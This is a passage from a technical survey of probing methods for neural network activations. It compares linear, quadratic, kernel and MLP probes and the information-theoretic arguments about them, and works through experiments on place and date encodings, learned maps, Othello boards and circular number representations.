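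A control score also depends on the representation, not just the probe. Hewitt and Liang's figures imply that the same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags from ELMo's first layer, 65.2% from its second, and 75.7% from a version whose layers above the word vectors were untrained. Random tags are easier to memorise when words are easier to tell apart. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reads out grammatical labels by prompting the model. Its method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

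### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a target T and an activation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the target before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, because that requires the true probabilities. But the average logarithmic loss of any probe q, written H_q(T | R), equals H(T | R) plus a term that measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. That term is never negative, so

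I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, an MLP that beats ridge regression measures the information more accurately. The loss is averaged over the whole population of inputs, so memorising the training names does not lower it.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to using selectivity to choose probes. The best possible probe for a control task is a look-up table that returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for unseen words. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly, even though learning a vocabulary is largely memorisation.

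Their main theorem implies that I(T; R) equals I(T; S) if different inputs always produce different activations, which is almost certain for vectors of real numbers. A network is a fixed function of its input S, and processing cannot add information, so I(T; R) cannot exceed I(T; S). It cannot be smaller either, because the input could in principle be recovered from the activations. A perfect probe for latitude would therefore score the same on every layer that has access to the whole place name, and the same on an untrained network that keeps names distinct, because it could identify the name and look up the coordinates. Its score would measure how well names determine locations and would not show what the model had learned.

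Their experiments show how far real probes are from this ideal. They trained 50 MLPs for each estimate and compared BERT, another early language model, with static word embeddings in 11 languages. In theory, BERT's activations cannot contain less information than a fixed vector for the same word, because the activation determines the word. Yet the estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish it was lower by 0.13 bits. They attribute the negative results to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data. Even with the most flexible probes they could train, the estimates depended on how easy the information was to extract. They call for a formal definition of "ease of extraction" but do not offer one.

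The two sides use similar controls. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that randomising the targets and randomising the representations are equivalent ways to correct a probe's score. The two sides disagree about which question a probe should answer. Pimentel and colleagues ask how much information an activation contains, while most researchers who probe for latitude want to know whether the model encodes it in a convenient form.

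### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction by the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. If Bob had the same trained probe as Alice, she would need −log₂ p bits to send a label to which the probe gives probability p. That is one bit when p is 1/2 and ten when p is 1/1,024. Bob does not have the trained probe, so Alice must also use bits to convey it.

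The online code does this without sending any weights. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels with no help from a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. If θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

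The message is short if the probe predicts well after only a few examples. The variational code charges for the weights directly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over weights, and training produces a distribution β that fits the labels:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here KL(β ‖ α) measures how far training has moved the weights from the prior, and the second term is the code length of the labels. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes both codes as the standard methods for neural networks.

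Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment on ELMo with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Online code, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the random tags had a much longer description length. Across ten probe sizes tested on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The variational code also removes units that a probe does not need. For layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

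Ridge regression already minimises a simple description length. Suppose Alice sends the weights w to a fixed precision, using a normal prior with variance τ², and the targets have normal noise with variance σ². The message length is then a constant plus

[‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖²] / (2σ² ln 2)

The expression in brackets is the ridge objective, with λ = σ²/τ² as in the Bayesian interpretation. Voita and Titov regard codes of this kind as very inefficient for neural networks, so they use the other two. Held-out R² measures only the quality of the predictions, so two probes with the same R² can have very different total code lengths. Reporting R² for several training set sizes would capture much of what the online code measures.

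### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition of information itself. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message has, in Shannon's sense, all the information in the plain text, but cannot use it without the key. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules that an observer may use:

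H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) over all f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no input) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability (or density) that rule f gives to the true value y after seeing x. If V contains every possible rule, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear rules, it is closely related to R². Let each rule predict a normal distribution with variance 1/2, centred on a weighted sum of the inputs. Then −log f[x](y) is the squared error plus a constant. Without the input, the best rule predicts the mean, so its average squared error is the variance of Y. The difference between the two entropies is therefore

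I_V(X → Y) = Var(Y) − (squared error of the best linear rule) = R² · Var(Y)

The R² of the best linear probe thus measures linearly usable information as a share of the target's variance. Unlike mutual information, it can grow as a network processes its input, just as decrypting a message makes it usable. A rise in R² from layer to layer therefore does not contradict the theorem of Pimentel and colleagues. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation that encodes a target in a highly nonlinear form can have high mutual information with it but little linearly usable information.

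Under this definition, the family V limits what the probe may compute, as Hewitt and Liang recommend, and the researcher should find the best predictor within V, as Pimentel and colleagues recommend. The definition also helps separate two roles of ridge regression. If V contains all linear rules, the penalty only helps find a good one from limited data, but if V contains only linear rules with small weights, the limit on the weights helps define what counts as usable.

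Xu and colleagues prove an error bound for a family of the second kind. If the total size of the weights is at most 1, the estimate from n examples is likely to be within a fixed multiple of M/√(4n) of the true value, where M grows with the square of the largest activation. The bound does not depend directly on the number of coordinates, which is a reason to limit the weights when there are thousands of them. In practice, the bound can be far too loose. In the birth-year experiment by Emneby and colleagues, the variance along the largest principal component alone was 25,570, so with 8,000 names the bound is above 140, while the target's variance is 1.

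The theory leaves the choice of V to the researcher. An MLP with one hidden layer is as valid a choice as a linear probe, and the two may yield different estimates of the usable information in the same activations.

### An argument from symmetry

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, propose a principle for choosing the family. At the end of a language model, a readout matrix Λ converts the final activation h into a score for every possible next token. Suppose two models with activations of the same width produce identical scores for every input x:

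Λ₂h₂(x) = Λ₁h₁(x)

If the columns of Λ₂ are linearly independent, multiplying both sides by the pseudo-inverse Λ₂⁺ gives h₂(x) = Λ₂⁺Λ₁h₁(x), so the second model's activations are the first model's multiplied by a fixed matrix G = Λ₂⁺Λ₁. G is invertible if the columns of Λ₁ are also linearly independent and the activations span the whole space. If the readouts have constant terms, the activations may also differ by a constant shift b, so in general h₂ = Gh₁ + b, an affine map.

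Nobody can tell from a model's outputs which of the two sets of coordinates it uses, so Lee and Kondor argue that a claim about what the model represents should not depend on that choice. The family of probes should therefore contain, for every probe on h₁, one that gives the same predictions from h₂. They also require the family to be shallow, which they define as being a finite-dimensional linear space. Every probe must then be a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list.

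They prove that, apart from the family containing only the zero function, the only continuous families that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Polynomials qualify because substituting Gh + b into a polynomial cannot raise its degree. A family containing sin(x), for example, fails because rescaling the input gives sin(2x), sin(3x) and so on, and no finite list of functions can produce all of them. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs of coordinates.

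This result depends heavily on how "shallow" is defined. MLPs of a fixed width also pass the symmetry test, because their first layer can absorb any affine change of coordinates. They are excluded only because the sum of two such networks may need a wider one, so the family is not a linear space. Someone who preferred to limit the number of hidden units could accept the symmetry argument and still use an MLP.

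### What degree-2 probes add in experiments

The simplest test of the hierarchy is a version of XOR, the logical function that is true when two values differ. Lee and Kondor took two features a and b, each −1 or +1, and embedded them in 64 coordinates with a random affine map. The target is whether a equals b.

| a | b | Equal? | ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | +1 |
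| +1 | −1 | no | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | −1 |

A linear probe gives each case a score of w₁a + w₂b + c. The two "yes" scores add up to 2c, and so do the two "no" scores, so no weights can put both "yes" cases above both "no" cases. If the four cases are equally common, the target has zero covariance with both a and b, so ridge regression gives both features a weight of zero for any λ. The product ab separates the cases perfectly. In the experiment, the linear probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.501, about chance, and the quadratic probe had 1.000.

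The failure is much less visible with a continuous target. Lee and Kondor drew widths w and heights h uniformly between 0 and 1, embedded them in 64 coordinates with some noise, and probed for the area wh. The area can be split up as

wh = w/2 + h/2 − 1/4 + (w − 1/2)(h − 1/2)

The linear part has a variance of 6/144 and the last term 1/144, so the best linear probe should reach an R² of 6/7, or about 0.857. The measured value was 0.853, and the quadratic probe reached 1.000. Nothing in the construction calculated the area, so even a linear probe can score well on a quantity it approximates from other features.

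They also tested subject–verb agreement in three sizes of Pythia. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical features, applied each one to a subject and a verb, and used the 60 resulting scores to predict whether the two words agreed in number. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random agreeing pair above a random disagreeing one. The rank-1 quadratic probe can use only one product of two weighted sums, plus linear terms.

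| Model | Linear | Rank-1 quadratic | Full quadratic | Gain of rank-1 over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.819 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.930 | 0.855 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.955 | 0.872 | 20.0 points |

The full quadratic probe did worse than the restricted one because it overfitted, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on the training pairs. Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb in each pair from different sentences so that a probe could not recognise the sentence. The model therefore never processed the two words together and could not have computed whether they agreed. The activations contain the grammatical number of each word, and the probe compares them. The gains show what a quadratic probe can compute from linear features, which is what Hewitt and Liang warn about, and are not evidence that Pythia represents agreement.

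The extra flexibility did not help with a feature of a single word. On Pythia-70m, a linear probe for whether a word was singular or plural had a balanced accuracy of 0.919 and took 38 seconds to train, while a full quadratic probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.917 and took 44 minutes. On Llama-2-7B, a full quadratic probe would have about 8.4 million weights, far too many for any of the place or date datasets to determine unless the weights were strongly restricted.

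### Limits of the symmetry argument

The proof covers only the final readout. Most studies of places and dates use middle layers, whose activations pass through further nonlinear layers before they affect the output. Two models with the same behaviour may therefore differ in their middle layers in ways that no affine map describes. Lee and Kondor acknowledge this and suggest that other symmetries may justify richer probes in those layers. Lee and colleagues, in their survey of linear representations, make the same criticism of earlier theorems. Those theorems also cover only the last layer, but researchers often cite them to justify linear methods in other layers.

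The proof also constrains only the set of functions, not the rule for fitting them, so it gives no reason to prefer OLS, ridge regression or lasso over one another. As a fitting rule, OLS does meet the symmetry requirement when its solution is unique, but ridge regression does not, because its predictions depend on how the coordinates are scaled. A fitted ridge probe's predictions stay the same if a researcher converts its weights to new coordinates, but they generally change if the researcher refits the probe in those coordinates with the same λ.

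Lee and Kondor measured how much changing coordinates affects the performance of refitted probes, using a reduced space built from probe directions in Pythia-70m. Over 20 random affine changes of coordinates, the standard deviation of AUROC was 0.0008 for linear probes, 0.0040 for full quadratic probes, and 0.19 for MLPs with a similar number of weights. This compact space of useful directions is an easier case than raw activations, which have thousands of low-variance directions.

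### Which conclusions the arguments support

The argument from mutual information concerns the weakest conclusion, that the information is present. A full place name guarantees this before anyone trains a probe. A poor score cannot show that the information is absent, since a better probe might find it. The information can be absent only where the activation lacks part of the input, as in the first embedding layer, where the vector for "Angeles" is computed without "Los".

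Usable information gives a precise meaning to the claim that a target is linearly readable. A high held-out R² from a linear probe is enough to support this claim, even if an MLP scores higher. But as the rectangle example shows, a target can be largely readable through other features that the model represents, so a high R² does not establish that the model represents the target itself.

The symmetry argument limits which claims about geometry are justified. Affine maps keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel, but they can change angles and turn a circle into an ellipse. At the final layer, whether the directions for latitude and longitude are perpendicular therefore depends on a choice of coordinates that the model's outputs do not determine.

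Comparisons between layers depend heavily on the measure. In ELMo, the first layer has higher linear accuracy for parts of speech than the second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second has higher selectivity, 31.4 to 26.0. Description length favours the first layer, which needs 96 kilobits compared with 115 for the second. Mutual information would give a tie if the probes were perfect. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer scores higher because words are easier to identify there, while Voita and Titov count easier learning as an advantage whatever its source. A study that ranks layers by how well they represent latitude also has to choose among these measures.

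None of these arguments establishes that the model uses the information a probe finds. A common defence of linear probes is that later parts of a network can easily read a linear feature, and the final readout is linear. But whether the readout responds to a feature depends on the readout's weights, which a probe's score does not measure.

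## Experiments that fit linear and nonlinear probes to the same activations

Researchers often test whether a model stores a fact linearly by fitting a linear probe and a more flexible one to the same activations and comparing their scores. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of word forms in recent language models, makes this comparison at every layer with a ridge classifier and an MLP. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026), a study of a sound model, treats the gap between linear and MLP scores as a measure of how nonlinear the encoding is. This interpretation assumes that each probe comes close to the best score its family allows. In several published comparisons, at least one probe probably scored well below that.

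### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted ridge regression and an MLP with 256 hidden units to all six of their datasets. They used activations from 60% of the way through each Llama-2 model, which is about layer 19 of 32 in the smallest. The table gives R² on held-out names.

| Model | Probe | World | US | New York | Historical figures | Songs, films, books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
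| 7B | Ridge | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| 7B | MLP | 0.897 | 0.819 | 0.204 | 0.775 | 0.746 | 0.467 |
| 13B | Ridge | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| 13B | MLP | 0.916 | 0.824 | 0.230 | 0.818 | 0.808 | 0.656 |
| 70B | Ridge | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |
| 70B | MLP | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.312 | 0.839 | 0.884 | 0.739 |

The MLP scored higher than ridge regression in nine of the 18 comparisons and lower in the other nine. Its largest gain was 0.020, and its largest loss was 0.097, for headlines on the 7B model. Gurnee and Tegmark base their claim that the representations are linear, or at least linearly decodable, on these results.

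World places is the only dataset on which the MLP did better than ridge regression for all three models, explaining 0.015 to 0.020 more of the variance. On the 70B model, it cut the unexplained variance from 0.089 to 0.074, or by about a sixth. Gurnee and Tegmark give no margins of error, but gains on all three models suggest that ridge regression misses a little of what the activations contain about location.

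Larger models score higher on every dataset with both probes, but the size of the increase depends on the probe. From the 7B to the 13B model, R² for headlines rises by 0.081 with ridge regression and by 0.189 with the MLP. The increase is larger with the MLP mainly because the MLP did so badly on the 7B model.

### What a tie or a lower MLP score means

With unlimited data and perfect fitting, an MLP could never do worse than a linear probe. Each hidden unit in Gurnee and Tegmark's MLP computes a weighted sum z of the activation and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Any weighted sum can be written as

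z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z)

so two hidden units are enough to reproduce a ridge probe exactly. Latitude and longitude together need four, which leaves 252 units free to improve the fit. If an MLP scores lower than ridge regression on held-out names, then either the training procedure settled on poor weights or the MLP fitted noise in the training set. Overfitting is a likely cause for the headlines, since the MLP has far more weights than there are headlines to fit.

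Gurnee and Tegmark may not have tuned the two probes equally carefully. They tuned λ for ridge regression, but for the MLP they give only the formula and the number of hidden units, with no learning rate, weight penalty or stopping rule. On the 7B headlines, the trained MLP scored at least 0.097 below what an MLP with the same architecture can achieve. A similar shortfall on another dataset could hide a real nonlinear gain by making the two probes tie. Starting the MLP from the ridge solution, or training it only on the errors that ridge regression leaves, would reduce this risk.

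A tie between linear and nonlinear probes is also stronger evidence when both scores are high. For world places on the 70B model, ridge regression has an R² of 0.911, so no probe could beat it by more than 0.089, and the tie is good evidence that a weighted sum recovers nearly everything. For New York places, ridge regression explains only 36% of the variance, and the MLP scores lower, at 0.312. The MLP's score gives no reason to think that the remaining 64% is missing from the activations, since the MLP failed to recover all that ridge regression found.

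When linear and nonlinear probes perform equally well, the result is little evidence of which features they rely on. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might have a separate direction for each country and no direction for latitude. A linear probe would then place every city at the centre of its country by taking a weighted sum of the country directions, and an MLP with the same inputs could do little better.

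A kernel probe avoids the training problem, because its weights have an exact solution. The study of sound embeddings uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts

ŷ(a) = Σ αᵢ k(a, aᵢ), with α = (K + λI)⁻¹y

Here k(a, aᵢ) is the similarity between a new activation a and training activation aᵢ, and K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training items. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* rescales every vector to length one and then uses the similarity exp(−2γ(1 − cos)), where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and γ = 1. It describes the result as an approximate ceiling for nonlinear probes.

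Whether kernel ridge regression works as a ceiling depends on γ. Uncentred activations from one layer of a language model often point in similar directions. If every cosine is above 0.9, the similarities at γ = 1 all lie between 0.82 and 1, where they are almost linear in the cosine. Kernel ridge regression then behaves much like ordinary ridge regression and will tend to score about the same, regardless of how the model stores the fact. Researchers who use this probe should therefore centre the activations or tune γ along with λ.

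### A map learned from descriptions

The gaps are much larger in an experiment by Xia, Chen and colleagues (*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, on sentences about an invented map. The map is a square, 100 km on each side, with 1,024 places at random positions. Each sentence gives the distance and direction from one place to another, but no coordinates. The place names are new tokens with no meaning outside the map, so their spelling gives no clue to where the places are.

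Xia and colleagues then probed the last layer's activations with OLS and an MLP that had two hidden layers. Before they trained the language model on the map, the MLP's R² for location was about zero. The table shows the results after that training. For the route task, they had also trained the model on descriptions of the quickest routes between places.

| Target | OLS, R² | MLP, R² | OLS, average error | MLP, average error |
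|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of a place (east / north) | 0.97 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 5.0 km | 1.2 km |
| Current position on a route (east / north) | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 18.7 km | 3.0 km |
| Distance between two places | 0.20 | 1.00 | 17.9 km | 0.85 km |

OLS may have larger errors than the MLP on single locations only because it has no penalty. Xia and colleagues fitted it to about 920 places using activations with 896 coordinates, and OLS predicts worst when these two numbers are about equal. If activations were normally distributed, the expected squared error of OLS on new places would be about (n − 2)/(n − p − 2) times the noise in the linear relationship, which is a factor of 40 for n = 921 places and p = 896 coordinates. The measured squared errors of 21.2 and 12.7 km² would then imply noise of about 0.5 and 0.3 km², less than the MLP's errors of 1.2 and 0.9 km². This estimate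 is rough because real activations are not normal, but it suggests that ridge regression could have matched the MLP.

No penalty would rescue the linear probe for distances, because distance is not a linear function of two positions:

distance = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²]

Xia and colleagues joined the activations of the two places end to end, so a linear probe's prediction has the form f(first place) + g(second place), where f and g are weighted sums of each place's activations, with any constant included in one of them.

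| Pair | True distance | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 km | f(A) + g(A) |
| B and B | 0 km | f(B) + g(B) |
| A and B | 50 km | f(A) + g(B) |
| B and A | 50 km | f(B) + g(A) |

The first two predictions must have the same total as the last two, but the true distances total 0 km for the first two and 100 km for the last two. So no choice of f and g can get all four right, for the same reason that a linear probe fails on XOR.

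This would be true even if f and g could be any functions of the two positions. For places spread evenly over a square, the best sum of this kind explains about 23% of the variance in distance, and it explains that much only because places near the edge are farther from everywhere else on average. The linear probe's R² of 0.20 is close to that limit, so its low score comes from using distance as the target and doesn't show that the model stores locations in a complicated way. Predicting both locations with OLS and then applying the distance formula would probably give errors of around 5 km instead of 18 km.

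The MLP's perfect score is equally weak evidence that the activations contain distances, since the MLP can calculate them itself from two locations. The model answers questions about the distance between new pairs of places with an average error of 0.11%, so it must work out distances somewhere, but the probe's score cannot show where.

The gap for positions on a route is harder to explain. Xia and colleagues fitted these probes to 20,000 routes, so overfitting cannot account for the linear probe's errors. The model may store the current position in a nonlinear form. Or its activations may contain the previous position and the direction and length of the latest move, from which the MLP calculates the current position. This requires multiplying the length by the direction, which a linear probe cannot do. Comparing the two probes' scores does not show which explanation is correct.

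Even the MLP can miss information. In another version of the experiment, Xia and colleagues trained the model only to answer questions about the map. Its average error on distances fell to 0.003%, but the MLP's R² values for location were only 0.46 and 0.53. They attribute the low R² values to the training, which did not directly reward predicting the place names. The choice of layer may also matter. The last layer's activation for a name affects only the prediction of the next token, so the model could keep the locations it needs for its answers in earlier layers.

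### Spatial relations and changes of viewpoint

A comparison of linear and nonlinear probes is hard to interpret when both score near the maximum, as they did in a study of a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave the model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and trained probes to identify which of six spatial relations each sentence described. The test sentences used objects absent from the training set. The linear probe's accuracy was 1.00 at layers 8, 16 and 24, and the nonlinear probe's was 1.00 at layers 8 and 16 and 0.97 at layer 24.

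Tehenan and colleagues take this as support for a linear representation of space. But the sentence states the relation, so a probe only has to detect which of six words or phrases appeared. The result shows that this information stays linearly readable up to layer 24. The experiment does not test whether the model computes where objects are, and because both probes scored perfectly, it cannot show whether linear or nonlinear probes suit the activations better.

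*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) reports another near-tie, in a model that controls a robot arm. The study used lasso and MLP probes to predict how the model's representation of the scene would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. Across 64 combinations of layer, time span and dataset, lasso had a positive R² in 61 and the MLP in 62. These counts compare the probes only coarsely, since an R² of 0.01 counts as much as one of 0.9.

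*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses a target that the text does not state. Each item describes a person who turns left or right several times, each time by a multiple of 90 degrees, and names the object in view after each turn. The model has to predict the object in view after the last turn. Linear probes identified the direction and angle of each turn with more than 99% accuracy in most layers, which is unsurprising because the text gives both. They did much worse at identifying which way the person was facing, which depends on all the turns so far.

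Yang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model trained on images as well as text. Linear probes for orientation were more accurate on the Qwen model, where accuracy rose over layers 1 to 20 and fell over layers 21 to 28. In preliminary experiments, MLP probes were more accurate than linear probes on both models, but accuracy was still higher on the Qwen model and still rose and then fell across its layers. Yang and colleagues describe these results without giving figures.

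The higher accuracy of the MLPs is weak evidence of a nonlinear representation, because orientation can be calculated from the turns. If a person turns twice, each time by 0 or 180 degrees, whether they end up facing backwards is the XOR of the two turns. An MLP could compute this from activations that contain only the turns. The pattern across layers is more informative. The MLPs' accuracy fell in the later layers, as the linear probes' did, which makes it less likely that those layers still hold the information in a nonlinear form.

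### Value estimation and essay grading

Making an MLP larger does not necessarily let it match ridge regression. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, used probes to predict how likely Qwen3-4B was to solve a problem, for use in training the model. The inputs were activations from the problem and from the model's reasoning, along with measures of its uncertainty about each token. Ridge regression's predictions had a correlation of 0.834 with the true success rates and an average error of 0.124. Seven MLPs, with one to nine layers of 512 or 1,024 units, had correlations of 0.754 to 0.814, although two had slightly lower average errors than ridge regression, the best being 0.117. The MLPs had dropout and early stopping to limit overfitting, and their scores showed no steady trend with size. Choi and colleagues chose ridge regression, partly because it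 takes little compute to refit as the language model changes during training.

The advantage of a flexible probe can also disappear on new kinds of data. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, predicted the proficiency of language learners from 6,049 essays in nine collections. They compared ridge regression, ordinal regression, logistic regression, an MLP regressor and an MLP classifier on seven embedding models. On essays from the same collections as the training data, the MLP classifier scored highest for six of the seven models. On essays from a collection left out of training, a linear probe scored highest for five of the seven. The average score over all probes, where 1 is perfect agreement with the human grades and about 0 is chance, fell from 0.587 to 0.379. This was barely above the 0.336 of a baseline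 that used only the lengths of essays, sentences and words.

Part of the MLPs' lead over ridge regression in this study probably comes from a weak penalty. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan fixed λ at 1 and trained on about 4,840 essays. Ridge regression did worst on the three models with 4,096 coordinates, where the number of coordinates was closest to the number of essays.

| Embedding model | Coordinates | Ridge, λ = 1 | Logistic regression | MLP regression |
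|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-0.3B | 768 | 0.610 | 0.571 | 0.175 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 0.624 | 0.626 | 0.603 |
| E5-Large-0.6B | 1,024 | 0.588 | 0.536 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 0.630 | 0.659 | 0.675 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.531 | 0.683 | 0.658 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.459 | 0.534 | 0.579 |
| Llama-8B | 4,096 | 0.486 | 0.583 | 0.598 |

These scores are averages over layers for essays from familiar collections. On the three widest models, logistic regression scored 0.08 to 0.15 higher than ridge regression, although both are linear, and it either beat the MLP or came within 0.05 of it. The MLP's score of 0.175 on Gemma-0.3B must come from a training failure, because ridge regression scored 0.610 on the same activations.

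The fixed penalty may also have affected a conclusion about layers. On Qwen3-4B, the linear probes' scores dropped in the later layers, and Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the representation of proficiency changes from linear to nonlinear around layer 25. They also found that ridge regression often predicted levels beyond the ends of the grading scale, especially for collections not used in training. Overly large weights typically produce such predictions, so a λ too small for the later layers could explain at least the drop in ridge regression's scores.

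## Experiments on numbers and game boards, where the form of the target matters

A linear probe tests whether a particular set of labels can be computed as a weighted sum of a model's activations. If the probe fails, the model may lack the information, or it may encode it in a form that a linear probe could read with different labels. The best-known example of this problem is a small model trained on the board game Othello, and it also occurs in studies of how language models store numbers.

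### Black or white, mine or yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model was given only lists of moves such as "C4", not the board or the rules, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty.

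At the best layer, linear probes were wrong on 20.4% of tiles and MLP probes on 1.7%. On a network with random weights, the lowest error rates were 26.7% for linear probes and 25.4% for MLP probes, so training the network reduced the linear probes' error by only 6.3 percentage points. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

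In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model with different labels. They labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, and "yours" otherwise.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer (%) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 | 25.0 |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 98.7 | 1.3 |
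| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 | 0.4 |

Their linear probe for black and white did slightly worse than the original one, but this difference is tiny compared with the effect of the labels. To see why the labels matter so much, write each property as +1 or −1:

| Disc | Player to move | Black? | Mine? | Black's turn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |
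| White | Black | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| White | White | −1 | +1 | −1 |

In every row, "black" equals "mine" times "black's turn". If the model stores "mine" and the turn as separate directions, recovering the colour is another case of XOR, which an MLP can compute but a linear probe cannot. With the new labels, the target is one of the stored features, so the probe doesn't need to compute a product.

The size of the original error fits this explanation. Discs occupied about 47% of the tiles in Li and colleagues' data. A probe that recognised every empty tile but guessed disc colours at random would mislabel half of the occupied tiles, or about 24% of all tiles. The two linear probes for colour had error rates of 20.4% and 25.0%. The explanation also implies that a linear probe for black and white would work well if researchers trained and tested it only on positions with black to move, because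 "black" and "mine" would then be the same label.

With relabelling, the researcher does the multiplication instead of the probe, and has to know whose turn it is to do it. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (the parts of the model that copy information between positions) that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. This suggests that the new labels are closer to the model's own computation, which relabelling alone would not show. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compared the two sets of labels in newly trained Othello models and found that the linear probe succeeded even in a model with one layer.

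This result turned the Othello model from evidence that a network can store a model of its world nonlinearly into evidence that it can store one linearly, though the activations were the same. Nanda and colleagues point out that whether a code counts as linear can depend on which quantity the researcher regards as natural. For example, a neuron that stores the square of a distance encodes distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly.

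### How circles can hold a number

The natural quantity for a number seems to be its value, but language models also store numbers in a way that repeats. A clock is a familiar example. The hour hand shows the time within a half-day and the minute hand shows it within an hour, and neither hand alone is enough. In the same way, a model can store a number n as a point on a circle of period T, using two coordinates:

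cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T)

On a circle with a period of 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 347 all fall on the same point, so the circle gives only the last digit. Circles with periods of 100 and 1,000 add the remaining digits.

Suppose a model stores the digits 0 to 9 perfectly on a circle of period 10, and a researcher fits a linear probe for the digit. The best weighted sum is

predicted digit = 4.5 − cos(2πn/10) − 3.08 sin(2πn/10)

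| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

The probe predicts the same value for 0 and 4, and for 1 and 3, because it can only measure a point's position along one straight line across the circle. Its R² is 0.63, and every prediction is off by at least half a unit. A penalty cannot help, because the probe already uses the least-squares weights and there is no noise to overfit. For the numbers 0 to 999 stored on circles of period 10, 100 and 1,000, the best R² is 0.61.

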